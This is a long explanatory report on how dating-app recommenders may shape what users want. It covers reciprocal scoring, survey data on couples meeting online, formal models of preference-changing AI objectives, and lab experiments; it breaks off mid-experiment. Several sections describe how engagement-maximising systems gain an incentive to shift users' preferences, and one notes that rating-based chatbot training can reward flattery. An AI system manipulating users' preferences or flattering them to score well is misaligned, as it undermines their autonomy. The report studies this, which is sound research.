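# How dating recommenders change what people want, and which preferences they should serve

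## How dating platforms choose whom to show, and what counts as a preference

A dating recommender is the algorithm that selects which profiles a user of a dating site or app sees, and in what order. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes the same kind of algorithm in social media, news, streaming and online shopping. Dating platforms train their recommenders on users' past choices. Those choices depended partly on whom the platform had shown, so a recommender designed to satisfy users' preferences may be satisfying preferences it helped to produce. This report covers how strong this influence is and which of a person's preferences a recommender ought to serve.

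*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes how recommendations work on CoupLink, a Japanese dating service with more than 1.5 million cumulative users. A hypothetical new user, Daichi, a 31-year-old in Tokyo, registers on Monday and turns on the recommendation feature. The app shows him a fixed number of women, one at a time, and he can like or skip each one. He likes four, three of whom mention hiking. The app logs every like and skip. CoupLink updates its models daily using members' registration details and usage logs, and on Tuesday Daichi gets a new list.

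Suppose the models have detected the hiking pattern. This is a guess, because CoupLink keeps the details of its models secret. Tuesday's list then contains more hikers. He likes several of them, and Wednesday's list contains even more. On Thursday one of the women likes him back, so the two can now exchange messages. By Sunday nearly all his likes have gone to women who hike. He may have preferred hikers when he joined, or come to prefer them during the week. Or he may have no such preference and have liked them because he saw hardly anyone else. His likes would look the same in each case, and next Monday's profiles will depend on them.

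### The parts of a dating recommender

Filters narrow the pool before any ranking begins. On CoupLink, the standard filters are distance and age difference, and many apps let users add their own. Because Daichi never sees the people a filter excludes, the platform can't learn how he would have responded to them.

Within the filtered pool, the platform relies mainly on behavioural signals such as likes, skips, messages and logins. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020), a survey of the research, separates explicit preferences, the features a user asks for in a partner, from implicit ones, which a system infers from the user's activity. CoupLink's models estimate four probabilities: that Daichi will use the recommendation feature tomorrow, that he will like a given woman if he uses it, that she will log in within the next seven days, and that she will like him back once she sees his like.

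The estimates are good. Given a random recommendation that drew a like and another that drew a skip, the model assigns the liked one the higher probability about 91% of the time. For the women's decisions to like back, the figure is 80%. Some of that accuracy presumably comes from distinguishing users who like almost everybody from users who like almost nobody, which is easier than ranking candidates for one person.

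Platforms have little data on a new member's preferences, so they use data from other members. Collaborative filtering predicts one user's likes from those of similar users. If Daichi and another man have liked the same six women, and the other man has also liked a woman named Rina, the system raises its estimate that Daichi will like Rina. In *Reciprocal Recommendation System for Online Dating*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2015) adapted the method to dating and tested it on data from a major Chinese site. They treat two users as similar in interest if they send messages to the same people, and as similar in attractiveness if they receive messages from the same people. Film recommendation has no equivalent of attractiveness similarity because only the viewers express preferences. In dating, it helps predict whether Rina will like Daichi. If she has written to men who receive messages from the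 same women as he does, she may well like him too.

The platform can do all this without asking anyone what they want. The feedback loop also extends beyond Daichi, because the men who resemble him chose from recommended lists too, and their choices now help determine his.

Recommending people to people, where success needs both sides to say yes, is called reciprocal recommendation. The simplest reciprocal score multiplies the chance that A likes B by the chance that B likes A back. Suppose Daichi has a 60% chance of liking Mio, who has a 5% chance of liking him back. He has a 25% chance of liking Rina, who has a 20% chance of liking him back. Ranking by his chances alone would put Mio first. The reciprocal score is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for Mio and 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 for Rina, which puts Rina first.

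Multiplication is only one way to combine the two numbers. *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (2022) lists several that researchers have tried, among them the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means. The choice matters even in this small example:

| How the system combines the two chances | Mio | Rina | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| His chance of liking her, alone | 0.60 | 0.25 | Mio |
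| Product | 0.03 | 0.05 | Rina |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.33 | 0.23 | Mio |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 | 0.22 | Rina |
| Harmonic mean | 0.09 | 0.22 | Rina |

The arithmetic mean lets his strong interest make up for her weak interest. The harmonic mean punishes lopsided pairs heavily.

CoupLink also multiplies the score by the chance that each person logs in. If Mio has a 95% chance of opening the app this week and Rina a 50% chance, Mio's score becomes 0.0285 and Rina's 0.025, so Mio ranks first again. (Daichi's own login rate multiplies both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the order.) Daichi therefore sees Mio first because Rina opens the app less often, which has little to do with whether he and Rina would suit each other.

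Sekiya and colleagues simulated the effects of such choices. They drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women from CoupLink's predicted behaviour and recommended 25 women to each man per day. Ranking women by the man's chance of liking them produced about 4.2 likes and 0.22 mutual likes per man per day. Ranking them by the full four-part score produced about 3.5 likes and 0.35 mutual likes. Even with the full score, only about 15% of the men got a mutual like on a given day.

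The simulation takes the predicted probabilities as fixed inputs. That is reasonable for comparing ranking rules, but it leaves out where Daichi's chance of liking a hiker comes from. The philosophers Milano, Taddeo and Floridi make a similar criticism of the whole field in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*. They argue that when designers treat recommendation as a problem of predicting preferences, they neglect where preferences come from, how easily they change and how much they depend on context.

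### How many couples meet this way

In about 2013, meeting online overtook meeting through friends as the most common way for heterosexual couples in the United States to meet. Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen (2019), in *Disintermediating your friends*, found that about 39% of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 had met online, against about 22% of those who met in 2009. For same-sex couples, the 2017 figure was about 65%. Of all the couples in their survey who had met online, 89% had been complete strangers. Friends and relatives had once introduced many couples and vouched for each person to the other, but most of these couples met without that help.

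More recent American figures are less reliable. *What If Smartphones Aren't Killing Romance — but Saving It?* (Follett, 2026) cites data from the same Stanford project showing that more than half of new couples in 2021 met online. That count includes social media and forums, so some of these couples may have met without a dating recommender. *How Couples Meet and Stay Together 2017* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2023) also reports that the sample shrank from 3,510 respondents at the start to 1,722 in the 2022 wave, and only a fraction of those can have begun a relationship in any one year. The Knot's *Real Weddings Study 2026* (2026), which counts only dating sites and apps, found that one-third of couples who married in 2025 had met through them, up from 27% in the 2024 figures. Its sample is large, at 10,474 couples, but The Knot recruits them from members of wedding-planning sites.

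Surveys of everyone in a relationship give much lower numbers, because many of those couples met before apps existed. YouGov (2026) polled 1,882 Britons in July 2026 and found that one in nine relationships began on apps, as did around one in five among people in their thirties. Almost half of current relationships in Britain had lasted more than 20 years. The University of Stirling's *Couples who meet online are less happy in love* (2025) reports that 16% of 6,646 people in relationships across 50 countries had met their partner online, including 21% of those whose relationships began after 2010. In the same data, the share ranged from 8% in Ghana to 33% in Poland (Institute for Family Studies, *Couples Around the World Who Met In Real Life Are Happier*).

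In January 2026 the polling firm SSRS (2026) found that 37% of US adults had tried a dating site or app and 6% were current users. Half of those who had tried one had been in a committed relationship with someone they met there.

Dating companies are struggling in late 2026. Global revenue from dating apps fell in 2025 for the first time, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026). Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, took in $853.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, down 1.2% from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *MTCH Q2 Deep Dive* (2026). Its revenue fell again in the third quarter, though its margins rose, IT-Times' *Match Group unter Druck* (2026) reported. Bumble is leaving the stock market in a $1.3 billion deal after a prolonged decline in users, according to KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal*. Several apps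 are moving away from swiping. Tinder has added a tab for in-person events, Bumble plans to replace swiping with AI matchmaking in some markets, and Grindr sells a $120-a-month tier that assesses compatibility and recommends dates. If people swipe less, platforms will have to learn what their users want from other data.

### What counts as a preference

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, in a questionnaire, a filter or a conversation. When SSRS asked people who had used dating apps what was very important in a match, 51% named similar family values and 9% named the other person earning as much as they did.

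A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from what they choose. Daichi's likes reveal a preference for hikers, whatever he wrote in his profile. Milano and colleagues note that this idea is conceptually close to the traditional aim of recommendation, which is to find the items most relevant to a user.

*Reflective endorsement* is a person's approval of one of their own wants after informed thought about it. If Daichi saw a tally of his likes, he might be content with it, or he might notice that he skips every woman over 30 and wish he didn't.

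*Autonomy* means governing one's own choices and how one's wants form, free of manipulation. It depends on how a want came about, so a person could endorse a want and still have had little say in acquiring it. Feeling in control is not enough for autonomy, since Stray and colleagues point out that placebo controls, settings that change nothing, can make users more satisfied.

A platform could judge its recommender by revealed preference, reflective endorsement or autonomy. Which standard it should use depends partly on whether recommenders change what people want or only whom they choose.

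### Menu, belief and taste effects

Suppose that a user's choices shift after some time with a recommender. The shift could come about in three quite different ways.

In a *menu effect*, a user's choices change because they saw different people, while their preferences stay the same. Suppose Daichi likes 40% of the hikers he sees and 10% of everybody else. On Monday his list has 5 hikers and 20 others, so on average he would like two of each. On Sunday it has 20 hikers and 5 others, so on average he would like 8 hikers and 0.5 others. The hikers' share of his likes rises from half to more than 90%, though his preferences are the same. To detect this, a researcher needs a record of everyone he saw as well as everyone he liked. Better still, the researcher can show him the same set of profiles, in the same order, at the start and end of the week. A pure menu effect would leave his answers to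 that fixed set unchanged.

A *belief effect* occurs when the user comes to believe something about a person, or about the chance of a reply. An app might tell Daichi that Rina is a 92% match, or he might assume she is likely to reply because she is at the top of his list. He then likes her because of what he expects, though he values the same things in a partner as before. ASU News' *How dating app algorithms are changing the way people meet* describes the work of communication researcher Liesel Sharabi, who has found that people who believe they are highly compatible with a match may approach the interaction more positively, which can influence how the connection develops. Researchers can isolate a belief effect by keeping the profile fixed, assigning the label at random, and asking users what they expect. If the label was false, they can also say so and see whether the users' interest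 falls back.

In a *taste effect*, the user comes to value different things in a partner. After months of profiles full of mountain photographs, Daichi might care more about the outdoors, including in women he meets at work. To rule out the other two explanations, a study has to show users the same test profiles before and after the recommendations, with the same information and no labels. It also needs a comparison group that received different recommendations by chance, because people's tastes drift anyway. The change should last after the recommendations stop and show up away from the app.

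Ordinary platform logs rarely meet those conditions. Even in a well-run experiment, if Daichi goes out with a hiker, enjoys it and wants to date more hikers, we can't tell from his choices alone whether he acquired a taste or discovered one he already had.

### Why dating is a hard case

Most research on recommenders concerns films, songs, news and products, but in dating the options are people with wants of their own. Milano and colleagues observe that users and providers are separate groups on most platforms but are normally the same people on a dating site. Every time the app shows Rina to Daichi, it uses some of her attention as well as his, and she may have no interest in him.

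Success is also rare and slow to observe. A streaming service learns within minutes whether somebody has abandoned a film. The couples in The Knot's survey had dated for an average of three years before getting engaged, and couples then stayed engaged for an average of 14 months. A platform that judged its recommendations by weddings would wait about four years for an answer, by which time its users and models would have changed. CoupLink retrains its models every day, so it needs quicker signals. A mutual like only allows two strangers to start talking, but CoupLink regards the chance that a user gets at least one as among its most important measures because it affects satisfaction and whether people stay.

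Few people know in advance whom they will love. Somebody who asks for a tall, well-read non-smoker is partly describing what they want and partly guessing who would make them happy, and the guess can be wrong. The platform's recommendations are also guesses. Sharabi calls it a myth that the apps' algorithms hold the secret to compatibility, because they filter and prioritise possible partners but cannot account for what happens between two people once they meet. If a user later chooses someone unlike the person they asked for, the recommender may have changed what they want, or they may have met someone they had not thought to ask for.

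## Formal models of a system that changes its users' preferences

In a formal model of a dating recommender, the researcher specifies users' preferences and how each recommendation changes them. Real users' preferences can't be read directly from their likes. The researcher then calculates which recommendations would score best under a given goal. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions, but they show which goals would reward a dating app for changing what its users want.

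### Adding changeable preferences to a standard model

Computer scientists often describe a system that makes a series of choices as a Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the system takes an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The designer looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

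Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- states *s*, such as who is in the dating pool and who has already matched
- actions *a*, such as the list of profiles the app shows next
- preference states *θ* (theta), such as what Daichi currently wants in a partner
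- a transition rule *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which gives the probability of the next state and the next preference state
- a reward function *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for each preference state

The transition rule covers Daichi's preferences as well as his circumstances, so a list can change what he wants. The model also specifies how he would score a list if he wanted something else, because each preference state has its own reward function.

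Carroll and colleagues define *θ* broadly, as a cognitive state that includes anything affecting how a person evaluates an action, such as beliefs and moods. Both a belief effect and a taste effect can therefore appear in the model as a change in *θ*, while a menu effect doesn't change *θ*. In their view, a mere change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function, but current methods of learning rewards from behaviour can't cleanly separate the two.

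A policy is optimal with respect to one preference state if it earns the highest total reward when we score every step by that state's preferences, including steps at which the person would be in a different state. If no policy is optimal with respect to every preference state the person could reach, the DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous*. The paper's example is Bob, whose recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to show them.

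To say that a system influenced somebody, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy as the baseline, under which the system does nothing, and call the resulting path of preferences the natural reward evolution. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it makes preferences follow a different path. The definition doesn't require intent, so it also covers a system that has no representation of a user's preferences and changes them as a side effect of maximizing likes.

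### Five lists for one user

Suppose Daichi can be in one of two preference states. In state A he mostly wants someone who shares his outlook on life. In state B he mostly wants someone who looks striking in photos. The app shows him one list at each of five steps and can choose among three kinds. The numbers are invented:

| List | Worth to him in A | Worth to him in B | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
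| Chosen for shared outlook | 6 | 1 | A |
| Chosen for striking photos | 2 | 9 | B |
| Unranked | 3 | 3 | A |

He starts in A, and the unranked list represents inaction. The example is normatively ambiguous because he prefers five outlook lists in A and five photo lists in B.

One natural goal, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, is to score each list by the preferences Daichi has when he sees it. Five outlook lists earn 5 × 6 = 30. The first of five photo lists earns only 2, but it moves him to B, where the other four earn 9 each, for a total of 38. The best plan is therefore to show photo lists throughout. With unranked lists he would have stayed in A, so real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

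The incentive appears only if the app plans over three or more steps, because only then do photos earn more in total than outlook. Over *H* steps, photos earn 9*H* − 7 and outlook earns 6*H*. The totals are 2 and 6 over one step, 11 and 12 over two, and 20 and 18 over three.

The best plan depends on the goal. If Daichi's initial preferences score all five lists, the best plan is to use outlook for every list, which earns 30 points against 10 for photos. If his final preferences score them all, the best plan is to use photos for every list, which earns 45. By the end of that plan he is in B and would give even the first list 9, though he gave it 2 at the time.

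A short-sighted system optimizes only the next list. When the user is in A, it shows outlook and he stays there. If he arrives in B, perhaps after a month on a different app, photos earn 9 and outlook earns 1. The system therefore shows photos and keeps him in B, although a single outlook list would return him to A. This is probably the closest case to CoupLink, whose score covers at most the next week.

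The app could also mix photo and outlook lists. The table below gives the total score for each mix when all five steps are scored using the same preference state. Five unranked lists would score a total of 15 in either state.

| Photo lists out of five | Total judged by A | Total judged by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 |
| 1 | 26 | 13 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 |
| 3 | 18 | 29 |
| 4 | 14 | 37 |
| 5 | 10 | 45 |

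With two or three photo lists, both A and B prefer the mix to the unranked lists.

Nothing in the numbers shows that A is the better self or that the app ought to protect it, though many readers will feel this way. If we replace "striking photos" with "people from outside his usual circle" and change nothing else, Daichi starts out lukewarm about such people and comes to like them a great deal, and an app that kept him in A would seem to be holding him back. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet most people would judge them differently. Whoever chooses the objective therefore has to judge which changes are good.

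### Why planning further ahead can reward influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the three-step result. Their theorem covers cases with two preference states, which we can call N (natural) and I (influenced). The person starts in N, moves to I only if the system takes a particular action, and can't return. Write *r̄*(*π*, *s*, *θ*) for the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited run, of following policy *π* from state *s* and preference state *θ*. The theorem's condition is that some policy *π* satisfies

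*r̄*(*π*, *s′*, I) − max *r̄*(*π_N*, *s₀*, N) > *ε*

where *s₀* is the starting state, *s′* is the state just after the influencing action, *ε* is a positive margin, and the maximum runs over policies that never influence the person. In words, the system can do better per step with an influenced person than it ever could with an uninfluenced one. If so, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon. The system pays for the influence once and collects the gain at every later step, so with enough steps the gain outweighs the cost.

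For Daichi the difference is 9 − 6 = 3 per step. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover him because he can go back to A, so his result rests on the sums above. That result depends heavily on how much photos are worth to him in B. If they were worth 6.5 instead of 9, the photo plan would need ten steps to pull ahead, and at 6 or less it never would.

Whether a real app has this incentive therefore depends on whether it could make its users easier to please. This is less obvious for dating than for videos, because a match requires both people to say yes. A man who comes to want the most striking women may get fewer replies. An app that counted mutual likes would gain more by shifting his preferences towards women likely to like him back, which could help him or just lower his hopes.

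Shortening a system's planning horizon doesn't always remove its incentive to influence users. A clickbait headline gets a click today but lowers the user's trust in later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead optimizes for the click without accounting for the lost trust, which a longer horizon can include. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A dating app could create the same problem by putting very attractive people who never reply at the top of each day's list.

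### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Applied to Daichi, they recommend the following:

| Objective | Preferences that score each list | Best plan if he starts in A | Best plan if he starts in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | 5 photos | 5 photos |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | 5 photos | 5 photos |
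| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | 5 outlook | 5 photos |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step with unranked lists | 5 outlook | 1 photos, then 4 outlook |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that step, but the plan may not alter their natural path | 5 outlook | 1 unranked, then 4 outlook |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for the next list only | 5 outlook | 5 photos |
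| Privileged reward | One state the designer selects | Outlook if the designer selects A, photos if B | The same |
| ParetoUD | Every state he could reach | A mix, such as 2 or 3 photos and the rest outlook | The same |

Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to real-time reward, whose weakness is the influence incentive just described. Final reward has a worse influence incentive because it ignores what the person thought beforehand. In Daichi's case, it favours the photo list even when planning only one step ahead. That list would leave him in B, where it scores 9, while the outlook list would leave him in A, where it scores 6. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings. The rater judges an answer after reading it, so the training can reward flattery.

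Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from satisfying new preferences, but it can lock a person into the old ones. If Daichi joins in B, the app shows him photos for as long as it uses those first preferences, and if he drifts to A by himself, it steers him back. Initial reward also doesn't remove all influence. In an example the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system serving his initial preferences would push him into poetry, which would change his preferences, and then keep him there even though he was miserable.

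Natural shifts reward avoids some of the lock-in because it scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system's influence. If Daichi starts in B, the app gives him an outlook list at the second step because he would have reached A by then with unranked lists. But the first photo list has kept him in B, and he rates the outlook list at 1. Natural shifts reward would also push the poet into poetry, as initial reward would. Constrained real-time reward allows only plans that leave preferences on their natural path. In most of the paper's examples, the only such plan is to do nothing. Neither objective rewards a system for helping people improve on the preferences they would have had without it.

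Myopic reward can still favour immediate influence, as with clickbait, and a myopic system may be less capable. Carroll and colleagues add that it isn't always obvious whether a system is myopic. Privileged reward is fine if the designer selects the right preferences, but finding them is the original problem. The poet example also shows that faithfully serving one set of preferences can lead a person away from them.

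ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, first keeps only the policies that score at least as well as inaction under every preference state the person could reach. The paper calls these policies unambiguously desirable (UD). From them, ParetoUD selects those that no other policy can beat under one preference state without scoring lower under another. It allows influence as long as every version of the person would accept the result. For Daichi, that permits two or three photo lists.

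Often, however, nothing passes the test. If the photo list scored −10 under A's preferences instead of 2, no mixture of the three lists would pass under both A and B, and the app would have to show unranked lists. The test also gives weight to preferences that may never exist. Daichi has never been in B, and only the app's photo lists would put him there. Yet five outlook lists, which would suit him best as he is now, fail because they would score 5 points under B's preferences, against 15 for unranked lists.

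Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are impractically cautious, and that there may be no definitive account of what is optimal when preferences change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wants are changing. Their model cannot directly express meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, including how they may be changed.

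### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A designer could try to predict how a new recommender would change its users and penalise those changes, instead of looking for a perfect objective. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) proposed doing this before deployment. It argued against simply making systems short-sighted, since these can shift preferences too. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gave the full method and tested it on simulated users.

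The researchers first trained a model of how preferences change, using records of the lists users saw and the items they chose. At each step, the model estimates the user's current preferences from that history and predicts the next choice. The researchers can then give it lists from a recommender that nobody has used yet, add its predicted choices to the history as if they were real, and predict how preferences would change. The method assumes a known rule connecting preferences to choices, because the records don't show preferences directly.

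The second step is to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues compare the predicted path of a user's preferences with two others. In one, the preferences never change. In the other, called the no-recommendation baseline, they develop as they would have without the system's influence. Ideally, this baseline would be the path of a user who could see and consider everything on offer. Since no such user exists, Carroll and colleagues substitute one who receives random lists.

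The penalised system maximises a sum of three scores for each item the user chooses:

*r*(current preferences) + *ν₁* × *r*(initial preferences) + *ν₂* × *r*(random-list preferences)

The weights *ν₁* and *ν₂* set how much the two comparisons count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. If Daichi starts in A, five outlook lists score 30 on each term, for a total of 90. Five photo lists score 38 + 10 + 10 = 58, so the penalty reverses the choice.

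It also worked in the simulation:

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Random-list preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system drove users to one region of the preference space, where they behaved more predictably. The short-sighted system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The rise in the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to maximise that sum. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 is a better guide to whether companies would adopt the method. Carroll and colleagues call the fall slight, but it is about 30%, and few dating companies with shrinking revenue would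 accept it voluntarily.

A company would also have to rely on a learned model of its users, which may overrate the system being tested. When the researchers trained the unpenalised long-horizon system on simulated users, their learned model estimated its sum at 7.17, but the true figure was 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system higher, so it could identify the safer system even though it understated the danger of the other. The test was also more likely to find a problem because the researchers chose a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to change preferences. They acknowledge that real settings may differ.

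The choice of baseline matters just as much. In Daichi's example, unranked lists lead to A. Suppose they lead to B instead, because browsing any long run of profiles teaches people to judge by photos. The penalised system's best plan is then one outlook list followed by four photo lists, which earns 91 points, compared with 70 for outlook lists throughout. The safeguard that had kept Daichi in A now helps move him to B, only because the assumption about what would have happened anyway has changed.

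In dating, it is hard to say what would have happened anyway. A random list still includes only people who joined the app, and seeing it could change a user's beliefs about who is available. Without the app, Daichi might have met nobody, or he might have met people through friends and colleagues, who would also have influenced his preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that inaction can be difficult to define and argue that designers should then be more cautious about influence. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify which baseline to put in the formula.

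### Growing sameness when preferences stay fixed

A recommender can also change behaviour on a large scale without changing anybody's preferences. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users, with ten new items arriving in each round. They kept every user's preferences fixed throughout the simulation. On average, users could foresee 98% of the value an item would have for them. Each user chose one item per round based on its expected value and its place in the list, since people tend to choose what they see first.

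The researchers compared six recommenders. Four resembled real ones: one ranked items by popularity, one matched item attributes to the user's, one followed the choices of the user's social contacts, and one used a form of collaborative filtering. Of the other two, one recommended items at random and the other, as an ideal, used the user's true preferences.

To measure sameness, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If Daichi and another man have each liked ten women, with five in common, the figure is 5/15, or about 0.33. Similar people should often choose similar things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

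Recommenders trained only once produced a small amount of extra overlap, which soon faded. With retraining every round on the latest choices, the extra overlap kept growing for every recommender except the random one, with no matching gain in how much users enjoyed their items. Users who did worse than they would have under ideal recommendations also tended to be the ones whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. CoupLink retrains its models daily, so the results with repeated retraining are more relevant to it.

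The growing sameness was therefore a menu effect: the order of the list changed what people chose, and those choices trained the next list.

Nader's *Dating Through the Filters* applies the simulation to dating and race. Nader argues that users of the same race on American dating sites often behave alike, and that many prefer people of their own race or white people. Collaborative filtering can therefore sort users along racial lines without any data on race. It then shows them more people of the races their group tends to like. They match with those people more often, and the system uses those matches as evidence for more recommendations of the same kind. Users whose preferences differ from their group's still get the group's recommendations.

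Nader gives the example of the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel, whose users complained that it showed them only people of their own race even though they had stated no preference. The developers replied that their data showed such users still tended to prefer their own ethnicity. The app had put an inference from behaviour ahead of what users said, and because it didn't show them people of other races, they had no chance to behave in a way that would prove the inference wrong.

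Chaney and colleagues' result supports the claim that collaborative filtering can make users' behaviour more alike. Nader suggests that it may also shape desire, citing research on filter bubbles, on YouTube recommendations and on how images affect implicit bias. The simulation can't support this suggestion because it held desire constant. It also models items, which can't reject users and don't run out. If a thousand men message the same fifty women, most of the men will get no reply, which may change their behaviour in ways the simulation leaves out.

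Nader favours mixing some random profiles into the recommendations, an idea from earlier work on bias in dating apps. The simulation gives it some support, since random recommendations were the only ordinary kind that didn't produce excess sameness.

### A widening gap in who writes first

In *Endogenous drivers of gender disparity in online dating*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a loop between men and women, unlike the loops so far, which run between a user and an algorithm. They ask how a small difference in who sends the first message could grow even if both sexes follow the same rule.

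In their model, each person is comfortable with a certain number of new contacts per week, counting both those they start and those they receive. Set that number to 1. Let *r_x* and *r_y* be the rates at which the two sexes send first messages, and let *s* be the rate at which people expect to receive them. When the two sexes respond in the same way, the rates change as follows:

d*r_x*/d*t* = (1 − *r_x* − *r_y*) × |*s* − *r_y*|

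d*r_y*/d*t* = (1 − *r_x* − *r_y*) × |*s* − *r_x*|

The first bracket is spare capacity, so people write more until they have all the contacts they can handle. The second term makes people adjust faster the further their incoming messages are from what they expected.

Suppose men write slightly more at first, so women receive slightly more. If both sexes are receiving less than they expected, men fall further short, so they increase their writing faster and the gap widens. Near full capacity, this happens when *s* is above 1/2, which means that people expect others to start more than half of their contacts, something both sexes can't have at once. When *s* is below 1/2, the gap tends to shrink as people approach capacity, though it may already have grown by then.

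For small gaps, Tan and colleagues derive the ratio of the final gap to the initial one as (2*s* − *Z₀*) / |2*s* − 1|, where *Z₀* is the initial number of contacts per person. If *s* = 0.6 and *Z₀* = 0.2, with men starting at 0.11 and women at 0.09, the gap grows fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.10, and the final rates are 0.55 and 0.45. But the total number of messages also grows fivefold, so men send 55% of first messages at the end, as they did at the start. The share becomes more unequal only when *s* is closer to 1/2. With *s* = 0.55, an initial share of 52.5% rises to 54.5%. So in this version of the model, the gap in the number of messages can widen without the share of first messages becoming less equal.

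The effect was strongest when Tan and colleagues restricted who could contact whom. On sparse random networks, where each person could contact about three others, nearly everyone ended up starting either all of their contacts or none. They treat the network as a stand-in for the platform's recommendations and suggest that limiting users to a few candidates could widen the gap.

The model explains how a gap grows, but the initial difference and its direction must come from something else, such as social norms about who makes the first move. It also depends on the unusual assumption that people who receive more messages than they expected speed up their own writing while they have capacity to spare. In a variant where they slow down, the gap grows at every value of *s*. To find out how daters respond, researchers would need to follow individuals over time and record the messages they send,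 receive and expect.

### Extensions in 2026

Recent work has extended these ideas from one user to whole populations. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) takes up the DR-MDP and treats alignment as governing how preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models many people, each with a personal AI assistant. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate *M* of its user's values *V* a fraction *λ* of the way towards *V*, so the new *M* is (1 − *λ*)*M* + *λV*. The assistant also pulls the user's values towards its estimate by *α*(*M* − *V*). Experience, other people and chance move the user's values as well.

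If *λ* is small, the estimate lags behind, and the assistant pulls the user back towards their earlier values. Suppose that after a divorce a man's circumstances call for values at 1, while he and his assistant are both still at 0. If experience closes a tenth of the remaining distance at each step, he would reach 0.19 after two steps without the assistant, but only 0.14 with it at *α* = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues find that a strong, unchanging pull of this kind risks locking in values that no longer suit people's circumstances. The user may not notice, because in the model people trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

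A dating recommender that relied heavily on old likes could have a similar effect, though the paper models general-purpose assistants. The paper also assumes that each situation has a best set of values, which is harder to accept for love than for social coordination problems.

None of these papers uses data from real daters to estimate how a list of profiles changes what someone wants. Daichi's move from A to B is an assumption of the example, and the simulated users in the 2022 paper shifted because the researchers had programmed them to. Carroll and colleagues wrote in that paper that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice. Measuring it for dating requires experiments on real people.

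## Laboratory experiments on recommendation and attraction

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign which faces a person sees, how often, and how an algorithm supposedly rates them. They can also show everybody the same profiles at the end, which rules out a menu effect. But these experiments are less realistic because researchers invent the profiles, nobody goes on a date, and the recommendations usually have minutes rather than months to take effect.

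### A compatibility badge and a familiar face

*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) compared open advice with a subtler method, showing people the same face several times. The second method relies on the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly.

Participants first took a fake personality test. Everyone received the same report, which was vague enough to fit almost anybody. In the first experiment, people rated its accuracy at 6.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, so most had some reason to trust the fictitious algorithm.

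In the dating experiments, participants then looked at photos of possible dates for one second each, 40 times in all. In the exposure group, four faces appeared five times each, mixed in with 20 faces that appeared once. The other groups saw 40 different faces. Everyone then rated how willing they would be to message each of eight people, on a scale from 1 to 9. The eight included the four repeated faces for the exposure group, and four people with a badge reading "+90% compatibility" for the badge group. The researchers varied which faces were repeated or carried the badge, so the looks of particular people can't explain the results.

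Experiment 3 divided 280 participants, all white and aged 30 to 49, into a badge group, an exposure group and a group that received neither. In Experiment 4, 198 of the 400 participants rated possible dates and the rest rated politicians they might vote for. The experiment also limited viewing of each final photo to two seconds.

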